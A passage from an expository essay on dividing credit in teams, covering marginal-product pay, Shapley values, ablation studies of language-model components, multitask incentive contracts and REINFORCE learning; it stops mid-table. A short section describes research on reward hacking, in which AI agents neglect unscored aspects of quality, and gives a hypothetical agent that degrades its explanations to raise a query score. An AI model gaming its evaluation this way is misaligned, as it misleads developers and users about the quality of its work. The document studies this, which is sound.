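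*The product exhaustion theorem* (Lee, 2010) recounts that Wicksteed proved the theorem without mentioning Euler. Flux made the connection to Euler in *Review of Philip H. Wicksteed's Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws*, and thought the relation too well known to need Wicksteed's pages of proof.

If output is √(ab), with a = 4 and b = 9, the total is 6. The marginal product of a is 0.75, so its four units receive 3 when each is paid its marginal product. The marginal product of b is 1/3, so its nine units also receive 3. The payments add up to the whole output even though the cross partial derivative is not zero, which makes this team production by Alchian and Demsetz's definition.

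If output is ab, a = 2 and b = 3 also produce 6. The marginal product of a is 3 and that of b is 2, so each input should receive 6, for a total of 12, twice the output. In general, if multiplying the inputs by k multiplies output by k to the power d, marginal-product pay totals d times the output. Here d is 2, because doubling both inputs quadruples output.

Wicksteed's essay also dealt with the older theory of rent, in which the landowner keeps whatever remains after paying for labour and capital. Under constant returns, this remainder equals the land's marginal product. In the first example, it therefore doesn't matter which input's owner is the residual claimant, since either one would pay the other owner 3 and keep 3. In the second, the residual claimant would pay the other owner 6 and keep nothing.

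Critics objected that individual contributions could not be separated, and that trying to do so would count some output twice. *Economic essays*, a volume in honour of Clark, answers them with Euler's theorem but concedes that the shares may not add up to total output if returns are not constant. The critics were right about the output ab, because marginal-product pay counts all of it twice. Wicksteed thought constant returns were a fair assumption for most businesses with a small share of their trade, but not for monopolies.

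Constant returns do not fully justify Clark's claim that people receive what they create. When output is √(ab), removing either input reduces it to zero. The marginal product is the effect of the last unit, and it is debatable whether that effect measures what all four units created together.

### Exhausting the output when effort is hidden

Returns are constant in the earlier team whose output is the sum of its members' efforts. If each member receives the marginal product of 1 per unit of effort, the payments add up to the output whatever the members do, and everyone chooses the efficient effort.

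This does not contradict Holmström's theorem, which is about teams that can base pay only on output. Marginal-product pay requires someone to count the units of each input. According to Flux, Wicksteed was willing to treat even "travelling" and "risk-taking" as inputs. A firm can log the miles a salesman travels more easily than it can measure his effort when he arrives.

Marginal-product pay can fail in a small team even when the inputs are visible. Suppose one member supplies all of a and another all of b in the √(ab) example, and they fix the pay rates in advance at 0.75 and 1/3. If the first supplies only 3 units, output falls to 5.20 but pay comes to 5.25, so the team owes more than it made. If they instead recalculate the rates from the amounts supplied, total pay always equals output, but each member receives half of it whatever the amounts. Starting from the original amounts, another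 unit of a adds about 0.75 to output but only about 0.375 to its supplier's pay.

Competition among many suppliers nearly removes this problem. If 100 people each supplied an equal part of a, each would keep about 99.5 per cent of what they added by supplying a little more, because one person's extra supply barely changes the rate. Clark's theory was about markets of that kind, which are very different from a pair of lifters.

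### Removing one part, or averaging over every order

Another way to value a contribution is to ask how much output would fall without it. When output is ab, removing either input reduces it from 6 to 0, so this method also credits the inputs with 12 in total. In their lecture slides *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a similar case to show that a group cannot always pay every member the output that would be lost without them. If every member is essential, each would have to be paid the whole output.

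Assigning credit by removing one member at a time can also give too little credit. Suppose a theatre has a lead actor and an equally good understudy, and the show earns $100 a night if at least one of them can perform. Removing either one leaves earnings at $100, so neither gets any credit.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides output into shares that always add up to the total. A member's share is the increase in output when he joins the group, averaged over all the possible orders in which the members could join one at a time. With an output of ab, whichever input comes first adds 0 and the other adds 6, so each gets 3. The actor and the understudy get $50 each. For the lifters, the first person to work hard adds $20 and the second adds $40, so each gets $30 of the $60 that their hard work adds.

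Shapley derived this rule from axioms:

- The shares add up to the whole output.
- Members who contribute in the same way to every group get the same share.
- A member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the members take part in two projects, each one's share of the combined output is the sum of their shares in the separate projects.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The last, linearity, is probably the hardest to defend as a matter of fairness. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that a different condition can replace both linearity and the axiom about members who add nothing. This condition is that a member's share must not fall if his marginal contribution to every group stays the same or rises. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition and the first two axioms.

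Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the value to games with a continuum of players, none of whom matters individually. The extension can be applied to inputs by treating every tiny amount of a and b as a separate player. If these players join in random order, those already present almost certainly contain a and b in their final proportions. Each player's credit is therefore its marginal product averaged over all scales of production, from zero to the actual one. If the output is ab, with two units of a and three of b, the marginal product of a rises steadily from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so the two units of a get a total credit of 3.

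The methods compare as follows, with the amount for a given first:

| Method | √(ab), a = 4, b = 9, output 6 | ab, a = 2, b = 3, output 6 | a²b, a = 2, b = 3, output 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-product pay | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 | 24 and 12 |
| Removal | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 12 and 12 |
| Shapley value, one owner per input | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| Aumann–Shapley | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 8 and 4 |

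Under constant returns, marginal products are the same at every scale, so the Aumann–Shapley method gives the same answer as Clark's. In the last column, it divides the output in proportion to marginal-product pay, while the ordinary Shapley value gives the two owners equal shares because neither can produce anything alone. Under both methods the shares add up to the whole output, and which is fairer depends on whether the claimants are the owners or the units they supply.

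### What an exact division does to effort

When two members supply a and b and output is ab, each member's Shapley share is half the output. With a = 2 and b = 3, one more unit of a would add 3 to output but only 1.5 to the share of the member who supplies it. The shares add up to total output, but each member has only half the incentive that efficiency requires.

Suppose that effort a costs a³/3 and effort b costs b³/3. (With the quadratic costs used earlier, every pair of equal efforts would break even.) Efficiency requires effort 1 from both, which yields a surplus of 1/3. With Shapley shares, the members settle at effort 1/2, and the surplus falls to 1/6. If each member instead receives the full amount by which output would fall without him, effort 1 from both is an equilibrium, but total pay is 2 and output is only 1, so a budget breaker must supply the difference.

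The loss is smaller when the members produce less of the output jointly. The Shapley value gives each of two members everything he could produce alone and half of what they produce only together. Suppose the lifters could see each other's effort and agreed to Shapley shares, with the $60 that the truck earns anyway split equally. If both work hard, each still gets $60. If one coasts, the worker gets $50 and the coaster $30, so coasting now loses him $30 in pay and saves him $25 of fatigue. Hard work by both is an equilibrium, but so is coasting by both. An equal split of the total would have left the coaster with $40. The incentive improves here because the lifters can see who coasted.

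A division that looks fair can also weaken incentives when people bargain over output after doing the work. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, assumed that people who cannot write detailed contracts in advance divide the gains by the Shapley value. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's and the tycoon's agreement to earn anything from his skill. An equal three-way split would give him 80, so he doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can do without this particular skipper, and his half share of 120 covers his cost.

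Changing the owner reduces the number of people who share in the chef's gain, but he still has to share it. If learning the cuisine cost 150, he would not do it under either owner, although the skill would be worth 90 more than it cost. He gets his Shapley value in both cases, so an arrangement can divide output fairly by Shapley's axioms and still discourage worthwhile work. This is possible because a rule for dividing existing output need not account for how much more the team could have produced.

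### Credit inside a neural network

A language model's many components jointly produce a score for every possible next word. These include attention heads, which bring in information from other words in the text, and feed-forward layers made up of neurons. Researchers can run the same text through the network again with one component disabled, which is called ablation, whereas a foreman cannot rerun the day with one lifter missing. Researchers therefore face the problem of dividing joint output without the problem of hidden effort.

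Shapley values are one way to divide joint output, and Neuron Shapley (2020, cited in Gong, Lu and colleagues' *Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) applies them to individual neurons. Calculating the values exactly requires the output of every possible group of components. There are over a million groups for 20 components, and the small language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so in practice researchers have to approximate the values or divide credit among only a few parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), for example, divides one head's importance among its three input channels. This leaves only eight combinations to consider, and the three shares add up exactly to the head's importance.

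Most studies instead use single interventions, running the network on one text and replacing one component's output with its value on a contrasting text. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that the result depends on the direction of the replacement. Removing a component's normal value from a normal run is like letting one of two hard-working lifters coast, which costs $40. Putting the normal value into a run on the contrasting text is like getting one of two coasting lifters to work, which gains $20. The difference between the two effects is the interaction between the component and the rest of the network.

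Researchers ranked attention heads both by taking them out and by putting them in one at a time. When the two texts differed by one word, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a task of choosing the right name, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task of comparing numbers. Taking components out undervalues those that have substitutes, while putting them in one at a time undervalues those that are useful only together. Individual scores also don't predict the effect of removing a group. On the name task, removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small did less damage than removing just the 26 in the known circuit, the set of components researchers had identified as doing the task.

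Estimating every component's effect from the gradient takes much less computation than measuring each effect exactly, but it gives marginal products, which can misrepresent the effect of a large change such as removing a component. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in GPT-2. A researcher can therefore correct much of the error by measuring a few components exactly, provided they are the ones that contribute most to it.

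### When later layers make up the loss

Removal is also unreliable because the rest of the network responds to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up about 70 per cent of the resulting drop in the score of the model's chosen word. Some later attention layers contributed more, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the score, lowered it less.

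McGrath and colleagues' model compensated for disabled parts even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Researchers who had seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout caused it by training the network to keep backup components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced the repair partly to the way networks rescale the sum of their components' outputs to a standard size, so that removing one component enlarges the contributions of the rest. On average, this rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though the amount of repair varied widely from case to case.

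McGrath and colleagues asked whether the credit should then go to the component that did the work in the intact network or to those that would have compensated for its loss. The theatre's two actors present the same problem. Measuring credit by removal gives both actors nothing, while the Shapley value gives the understudy half, even if she never goes on stage. In *Shapley Value*, the game theorist Sergiu Hart (2008) describes the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. It is therefore a poor record of who performed on a given night, but it may be a good guide to how much the theatre should worry about losing either actor.

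Gong and colleagues studied a task for which backup attention heads are well documented. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to somebody, GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" as the next word. Three heads produce most of this preference. Removing all three changed the preference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

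Gong and colleagues proved that no score calculated for each component in the intact network can always distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They instead measured the effect of removing each head both in the intact network and after removing the main heads, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact network. When they first removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, in place of the main heads, the figure fell to about 40 per cent. The method therefore finds backups for particular heads, and the researcher has to know which heads to remove first.

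Researchers do not always find backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the parts of four models that represent whether something is alive. It removed the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 85 per cent of the behaviour, then searched again and found almost nothing to take its place. No second small group of attention heads did the same job, though the search could have missed a larger, more scattered backup.

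More recent evidence suggests that some apparent backups were active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested four language models on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57 per cent of the effect. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, instead of deleting it. A backup that switched on after a failure should do little until the signal had fallen far enough, then respond sharply.

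Of the 81 downstream components that the signal could reach, 68 responded in proportion to the change. Of these, 52 were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, which counteract the main neurons even in normal operation. If a main neuron adds 6 to the right answer's score and a counterweight subtracts a third of whatever the neuron adds, their combined contribution is 4. Removing the neuron therefore lowers the score by only 4, because the counterweight stops subtracting its 2, though it can look as if another component took over a third of the neuron's work.

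In that example, 6 is how strongly the neuron pushed and 4 is how much the answer depended on it, so the smaller number is not an error. But the account probably does not cover all compensation. Ahmad and colleagues used a single main task and chose components whose output related to words for truth and falsity. On GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. In their tests, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation, much less than earlier work suggested. This may be because reversing a signal, unlike deleting it, need not reduce the total.

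## Pay when only some contributions can be measured

An employer can usually measure only some of what a worker does. A school, for example, can count correct answers on a test but can't measure how curious its pupils have become. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) showed that paying for only the measurable part can be worse than paying for none of it, so the best contract may ignore even an accurate measure.

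One of their examples was a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect creative thinking to drill pupils in the skills the test measured. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her pupils the test answers.

### One worker with two tasks

In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides his effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that she can't. Write a₁ for his effort on the measured task and a₂ for his effort on the unmeasured one. Together they cost him C(a₁, a₂) and are worth B(a₁, a₂) to her. She sees a₁ plus a random error, and pays him a fixed wage plus β for each unit she sees. If he puts some effort into both tasks, he chooses it so that

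∂C/∂a₁ = β and ∂C/∂a₂ = 0.

The worker gets nothing for the unmeasured task, so he does only as much of it as he is willing to do without extra pay. Holmström and Milgrom assumed that this is often a fair amount, because people like to do a certain amount of work on the job.

Suppose effort on either task makes effort on the other more tiring, so that the cross partial derivative of C is positive. (Alchian and Demsetz's test for team production used the cross partial derivative of output.) When β rises, the worker puts more effort into the measured task. This pushes the marginal cost of the unmeasured task above zero, so he cuts back on it until its marginal cost is zero again. If doing one task makes the other easier, raising β increases effort on both.

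When the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate is

β = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂,

where subscripts stand for partial derivatives. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the worker withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit he adds to the measured one. The best rate is thus the value of another unit of the measured task minus the value of the work it displaces. If a unit of test drill and a unit of class discussion are each worth 1, and each unit of drill displaces half a unit of discussion, the best rate is 0.5. If discussion is worth 3 a unit, the best rate is −0.5, which would penalise teachers for high scores. A teacher could get round that penalty by throwing marks away, and the school would then do best to pay nothing for scores at all.

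### When a flat wage is best

The effect is strongest when the two tasks draw on a single pool of effort and the employer needs both. Suppose a worker's cost of effort is (T − 1)²/2, where T is his total effort, so he supplies one unit without extra pay. The value of his work is the smaller of his two efforts. On a flat wage, he doesn't care how he divides his effort, so he splits it evenly when the employer asks him to, and the value is 1/2.

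If the employer pays β per unit for the measured task alone, the worker raises his total effort to 1 + β. He puts all of it into that task, because effort on the other task is just as tiring and earns nothing, and the value of his work falls to zero.

| Pay per unit | Measured task | Unmeasured task | Value | Value minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (flat wage) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
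| 0.1 for the measured task | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 for the measured task | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 for both, if she could measure both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The measure in this example has no error and the worker doesn't mind risk, yet the flat wage is still the best the employer can do. Even a tiny payment for the measured task would lead him to put all his effort there, because he is otherwise indifferent between the tasks. With less extreme effort costs, he would shift only part of his effort.

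Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can easily check the completion date but can't easily measure the contractor's care or helpful advice. Commercial builders work to more standard specifications, so their customers can monitor quality, and their contracts often reward finishing on time.

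They gave a similar warning about teams. If people divide their time between their own projects and joint work in which nobody can tell who did what, rewarding the individual projects is dangerous because people may neglect the joint work.

### A measure that is right on average

Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) studies contracts that pay a worker based on a measure that differs from the employer's goal. Such contracts generally fail to produce efficient effort, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. How well they work depends on how similarly effort affects the measure and the goal.

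For example, an employer might count a technician's repairs. On half of the days the faults are trivial, and a unit of effort adds 1.5 to the count but only 0.5 to the value of the factory's output. On the other days the faults are serious, and a unit of effort adds 0.5 to the count and 1.5 to the value. The technician knows which kind of day it is, but the employer sees only the count. Over all days, a unit of effort adds an average of 1 to each.

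If effort a costs a²/2 and he earns 1 for each repair counted, he gives effort 1.5 on trivial days and 0.5 on serious ones, for an average surplus of 0.125. The repair count is right on average, but it rewards effort most when effort is worth least. Swapping the two effort levels would raise the surplus to 0.625, while the best pay rate, 0.6 per repair, raises it only to 0.225. A cruder count that rose by 1 for each unit of effort on every day would yield 0.5.

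### Separating the tasks

An employer who can't measure a task can sometimes give it to a different worker from the one who does the measurable tasks. Holmström and Milgrom analysed two identical workers who divide many small tasks between them. The best arrangement makes only one worker responsible for each task, because sharing responsibility would expose both to the errors in measuring it. One worker does all the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives and less effort, while the other does the rest with strong incentives.

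Suppose there are five workers like the one above, and the value of their work is the smaller of their total efforts on the two tasks. On flat wages, they produce 2.5. Now suppose three of them do only the unmeasured task on a flat wage and supply 3 units in total, while the other two do only the measured task, are paid 0.5 a unit and supply 1.5 units each. The value rises to 3, or 2.75 after subtracting the cost of the extra effort.

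This works only if the tasks can be separated. Holmström and Milgrom conceded that a worker on piece rates may always be able to work faster by attending less to detail, whatever his job description.

Owning the result can also give a worker reason to do the unmeasured task. When Holmström and Milgrom wrote, fast-food franchisees paid chains such as McDonald's at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. They argue that a franchisee who chases sales still has reason to look after the restaurant because he owns its future value, a reason that a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would lack. Employers can also restrict the activities that compete with the unmeasured task, which may be why officials on fixed salaries face more rules than salespeople on commission.

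### Evidence from factories and elsewhere

Testing the theory requires data on work that the employer doesn't measure. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, collected such data in five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarms. Managers recorded how much each person produced, but they inspected at most 5 per cent of the products and did not note who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced it to its maker.

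Each worker spent one period, typically a day, with a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and another with only a letter of encouragement. Half of the workers, chosen at random, had the bonus first. It came to roughly 40 per cent of base pay. These are the estimated effects of the bonus compared with the letter:

| Usual pay | Output per hour | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
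| Fixed hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | No statistically significant rise |

Hong and colleagues suggest that people already on piece rates were working near their limit, so the bonus changed little.

The defect figures are less alarming than they look. On average, workers made 1.2 per cent of all the mistakes they could have made in the letter period and 1.6 per cent in the bonus period. The percentage increases come from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, and because a quarter of the hourly rates were zero, the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. They report that its size did not affect their conclusions. Output net of defects still rose. The experiment is good evidence that pay for quantity draws effort away from hidden quality, but the loss was much smaller than the collapse in the worked example.

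Other studies have found smaller distortions, or none. Hong and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, where managers could see the quality of the work and a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. Car windscreen fitters on piece rates had to redo faulty installations at their own cost. When an economics journal paid referees to report on time, they reported sooner and their recommendations to the editor were as good as before, though their anonymous comments to authors got slightly shorter. Experiments in Kenya and India found that paying teachers for results raised scores on the rewarded measures without lowering scores on the others.

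In most of these cases, workers knew that someone could see the unrewarded side of their work, and many expected to stay with the same employer. Hong and colleagues therefore recommend observing that side of the work, and perhaps publishing the results, even if pay can't depend on it. Similarly, in the evidence on peer pressure, supermarket cashiers worked faster simply because their peers could see them.

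Prendergast (1999) predicted that complex jobs will typically not have explicit performance contracts. If so, large distortions would be hard to find in ordinary workplaces, since employers would avoid the contracts most likely to cause them.

### Measuring one part of an agent better

Holmström showed that any additional signal about effort improves the contract for a worker with a single task. With several tasks, an accurate signal about one of them may be useless. It does not harm an employer who can commit to ignoring it, so in Holmström and Milgrom's model better measurement lowers output only if she ties pay to it.

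Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that better measurement can cause trouble even when the employer chooses her contract well. Employers often promise a bonus based on their own judgement, and no court can enforce that promise. An employer has reason to keep it because, if she breaks it, she will have to rely on objective measures from then on. Once those measures are close to perfect, she loses little by breaking her promise, so workers stop believing it.

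For example, suppose the relationship is worth 10 a year with the promise and 7 without it, and the promise is believable only if breaking it costs her at least 2 a year. If a better measure raises the value without the promise to 8.5, breaking the promise costs her only 1.5, so it is no longer believable and the relationship is worth 8.5 instead of 10. Baker and colleagues also found that in some circumstances a more accurate measure can strengthen the promise by making the relationship itself more valuable.

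Computer scientists have applied the multitask model to single AI systems. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car. Its designer can easily reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can't easily reward it for accommodating other drivers. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which its developers score. If the agent responds partly to the score and partly to what the developers want, it puts too little effort into the unscored aspects.

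Wang and Huang recommend scoring more aspects, but their formula shows that scoring just one can be worse than scoring none. In an example with three equally valuable aspects, the agent gives a scored aspect twice the weight of an unscored one, and the quality of each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it. With an effort budget of 1, total quality is 1.73 if the developers score nothing. It falls to 1.63 if they score one aspect, rises to 1.67 with two, and returns to 1.73 only with all three. This calculation omits a possible benefit of scoring, because with a fixed budget a score can redirect effort but not increase it.

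Wang and Huang, who ran no experiments, predict that the problem will grow as agents get more tools, because results often depend on how well an agent uses tools together. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and developers are unlikely to expand their tests that fast.

They also leave systems of several agents to future work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) illustrates hidden effort with a gold miner who has only one task. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) likens the interacting dimensions of a model's output to tasks that compete for a worker's effort, but it is about how to combine outputs. Holmström and Milgrom's warning about rewarding individual projects alongside joint work comes closest to a claim about subagents, though they were writing about employees. The claim that better measurement of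 one subagent can lower an agent's total output is therefore only an inference from these models.

Suppose the database agent in the data-analysis program described earlier has a limited amount of computation to divide between running its own queries and explaining the results to the analyst. If the developer trains the agent on a score for its queries alone, the queries may improve while the explanations get worse. The analyst then misreads correct data, and the final answer is worse. Using the score only to find faults, without rewarding the agent for it, would not create this incentive.

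The harm also depends on the agent having explained its results without a specific reward for doing so. A part that contributes nothing unless it is rewarded has no voluntary effort to divert. A language model that already tends to be helpful has more voluntary effort that could be diverted, much like the worker who supplied one unit without pay.

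## Learning units that all receive the same reward

If a developer trains the database agent on the whole program's final score instead of a score for its queries alone, the agent has no incentive to neglect its explanations, because bad explanations lower the final score too. The units of a neural network can learn in the same way. After each attempt, every unit receives the same number, called a broadcast reward, and adjusts its own connections to raise it. The researchers who developed this method described the units as self-interested members of a team.

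### Hedonistic neurons

The description goes back to Harry Klopf, who worked at a US Air Force laboratory. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, Klopf (1972) compared brains with societies. Both are networks of similar elements that can recover lost functions after many of those elements die. He thought a brain's ability to adapt might come entirely from single neurons adjusting to their own circumstances, as people do. Drawing on Aristotle's view that people aim at happiness, he proposed that neurons are hedonists. He equated a neuron's pleasure with excitation, the electrical change that makes it more likely to fire, and its pain with inhibition, which makes it less likely to fire.

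In his theory, a neuron that has just fired waits a few hundred milliseconds or more. If more excitation arrives within about a second, the neuron strengthens the excitatory connections that made it fire. If inhibition arrives, it strengthens the inhibitory connections that were active at the time. Over time it tends to receive more excitation and less inhibition.

This rule doesn't refer to the good of the animal, so a ring of neurons that kept exciting each other would satisfy it. According to the *Review of "The Hedonistic Neuron"* (1983), Klopf's later book therefore limited the pursuit of excitation to rule out an epileptic outcome. In the 1972 version, regions deep in the brain also send general excitation to its command centre when the animal's decisions lead towards a healthy bodily state, and general inhibition when they lead away from one. Each neuron thus receives its own reward,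 and the brain has to arrange these rewards so that they serve the whole animal.

Barto and Anderson (1985), in *Structural Learning In Connectionist Systems*, credited Klopf with the idea of a network as a team of self-interested agents, but they gave every element the same reward, based on the environment's evaluation of what the network does. Barto published a longer paper on such elements in the same year, *Learning by Statistical Cooperation of Self-Interested Neuron-Like Computing Elements*. According to *Democratic Reinforcement*, their only feedback is a signal that the environment broadcasts to all of them.

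### Two elements and a shared verdict

Barto and Anderson's smallest network had two elements. The first saw a signal, either 0 or 1, and sent its output to the second, which chose the action with no other information. Both elements got a reward 90 per cent of the time when the action matched the signal, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If the second element ignored the first, they could earn a reward only half of the time.

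The sender's best code and the receiver's best response depend on each other, so the two elements had to learn together. In each of 100 runs they came within 2 per cent of the best possible performance in fewer than 1,500 trials. In about half the runs both passed the signal on unchanged, and in the rest both reversed it.

Barto and Anderson compared the connection between the elements to a "binding agreement" by which players in game theory form a coalition. But the agreement doesn't need to be binding, because the elements receive the same reward and neither could gain by breaking it.

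The multiplexer, a circuit in which some inputs form an address that selects which other input to copy to the output, was a harder test. With two address bits and four data bits, there are 64 possible inputs. A network of five elements with 39 adjustable weights learned the task in all 30 runs, after 133,149 trials on average, or about 2,080 for each input. A plain lookup table could learn it in 64 trials, since a penalty for one of two answers shows that the other is right. The experiment was meant to show that hidden elements, whose outputs the environment never sees, could develop useful roles without anyone specifying them.

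Barto and Anderson explained why learning from a shared reward takes so long. Even if the environment follows fixed rules, one element's action seems to have a random effect on the reward, because the reward also depends on what the other elements do. That effect also changes as the others learn.

### The rule for one unit

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, put this kind of learning on a firmer footing with a family of rules that he named REINFORCE. Suppose a unit receives inputs x₁, x₂ and so on through connections with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. It adds up the weighted inputs to get s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and fires with probability

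p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Let y be 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it stays silent. Every unit in the network then receives the reward r and changes each of its weights by

Δwⱼ = α · r · (y − p) · xⱼ,

where α is a small positive number, the learning rate.

Suppose a unit with an input of 1 fires with probability 0.6. If it fires and the reward is 1, its weight rises by 0.4α and it becomes more likely to fire on that input. If it stays silent and the reward is 1, its weight falls by 0.6α. A reward of 0 leaves the weight unchanged, and a reward of −1 reverses the sign of each change.

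To see what the rule does on average, fix the unit's input and let R₁ be the average reward when the unit fires and R₀ the average when it doesn't. Both averages take in everything the other units might do. The unit fires with probability p and then changes its weight by α(1 − p)xⱼ times the reward. It stays silent with probability 1 − p and then changes it by −αpxⱼ times the reward. The average change is therefore

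α · p(1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀) · xⱼ.

The team's average reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. A small increase in wⱼ raises p at the rate p(1 − p)xⱼ, so it raises the average reward at the rate p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)xⱼ. The unit's average change is α times exactly this slope. It holds for every unit at once, and Williams's theorem states it for the whole network:

E[ΔW | W] = α · ∇E[r | W],

where W is the list of all the weights, E means the average, and ∇ means the list of slopes, one per weight, also known as the gradient. Each unit uses only its own inputs, its own action and the common reward, but together the units climb the gradient of the team's reward on average. No unit needs to know how it connects to the others, whereas backpropagation uses the connections to calculate each unit's effect.

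This version assumes that the network has no loops and that the reward depends only on the latest input and response. Williams extended it to networks with loops and to rewards that arrive at the end of an episode, by having each unit sum its (y − p)xⱼ terms over the episode. For neurons that fire continuously, *Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn* (2019) shows that the rule follows the gradient only in limited situations, such as when a neuron's firing does not affect the statistics of its own inputs.

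The theorem gives the average direction of learning but does not guarantee where learning ends. Williams had no general proof that the units settle, and in simulations they tended to settle at local maxima, where no small change helps but a large one might. If a unit earns 1 by firing and 0.9 by staying silent, the rule strengthens whichever action the unit takes, and an early run of silence may leave it permanently silent. Williams reported that the method was "generally very slow even when it succeeds".

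### A reward that can be copied

Holmström's theorem does not apply to learning units that all receive the same reward, because they do not divide it. In the earlier team, whose output is the sum of its n members' efforts, equal shares led each member to give effort 1/n. If every member received the whole output, each would gain the full value of any extra effort and would choose the efficient effort of 1. But a team of ten could not fund this from its output, because it would produce 10 and have to pay its members 100 in total.

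A team of ten people whose output is worth 10 can pay each member the full 10 only if an outsider supplies the other 90. A reward in a computer is a number, so a program can send 10 to each of ten units without anyone supplying the total of 100. With this broadcast reward, each unit's marginal share is 1, as efficiency requires, and no budget forces the shares to add up to 1, so the contradiction in Holmström's proof doesn't arise. Wolpert and Tumer call this way of rewarding a group of programs the traditional "team game" approach.

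Units in a neural network also have no private cost of effort, so even a small share of the reward r would be enough, as it was for the managers in Groves's model. A unit that receives a hundredth of r makes the same changes as one that receives all of r and has a hundredth of the learning rate.

If the units did have private costs, giving each one the full reward would still remove the reason to free ride, but would not guarantee efficient effort. Suppose each lifter received the whole value of the load. If his partner works, coasting loses him $40 and saves him $25 of fatigue, so he works. If his partner coasts, working gains him only $20 and costs him $25, so he coasts as well. Both lifters working is now an equilibrium, which it was not under an equal split, but both coasting remains one.

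For a pair that learns, the result depends on where they start. If each lifts hard with some probability and adjusts it by Williams's rule, a lifter's probability rises on average when his partner lifts hard more than a quarter of the time. Two lifters who start at 50 per cent therefore tend to learn to work, and two who start at 10 per cent tend to learn to coast. Mutual coasting is a local maximum, because the surplus falls if only one of them starts working. Under an equal split, they would tend towards coasting from any starting point.

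### The noise from everyone else

When all units receive the same reward, each must still infer how its own action affected it. Suppose 100 units each fire half of the time, independently, and the reward is the number that fire. Firing is always the right choice, but each unit contributes only 0.25 to the reward's variance of 25, or 1 per cent.

It helps the units to subtract a baseline, which is usually a running average of past rewards. The rule becomes

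Δwⱼ = α · (r − b) · (y − p) · xⱼ,

where b is the baseline, here 50. The theorem still holds, provided that b does not depend on what the unit has just done. A unit that fires when only 45 units do so then lowers its weight, although it did the right thing. With 100 units, an adjustment goes in the right direction half of the time and in the wrong direction 42 per cent of the time. In the remaining 8 per cent of trials exactly 50 units fire, and nobody learns anything.

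In units of α, a unit's adjustment averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 2.5, nearly all of it due to the other 99 units. The table shows how these figures change with team size. The last column gives the number of trials after which a unit's average adjustment is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance.

| Units | One unit's share of the variance | Noise in one adjustment, as a multiple of its average | Trials needed |
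|---|---|---|---|
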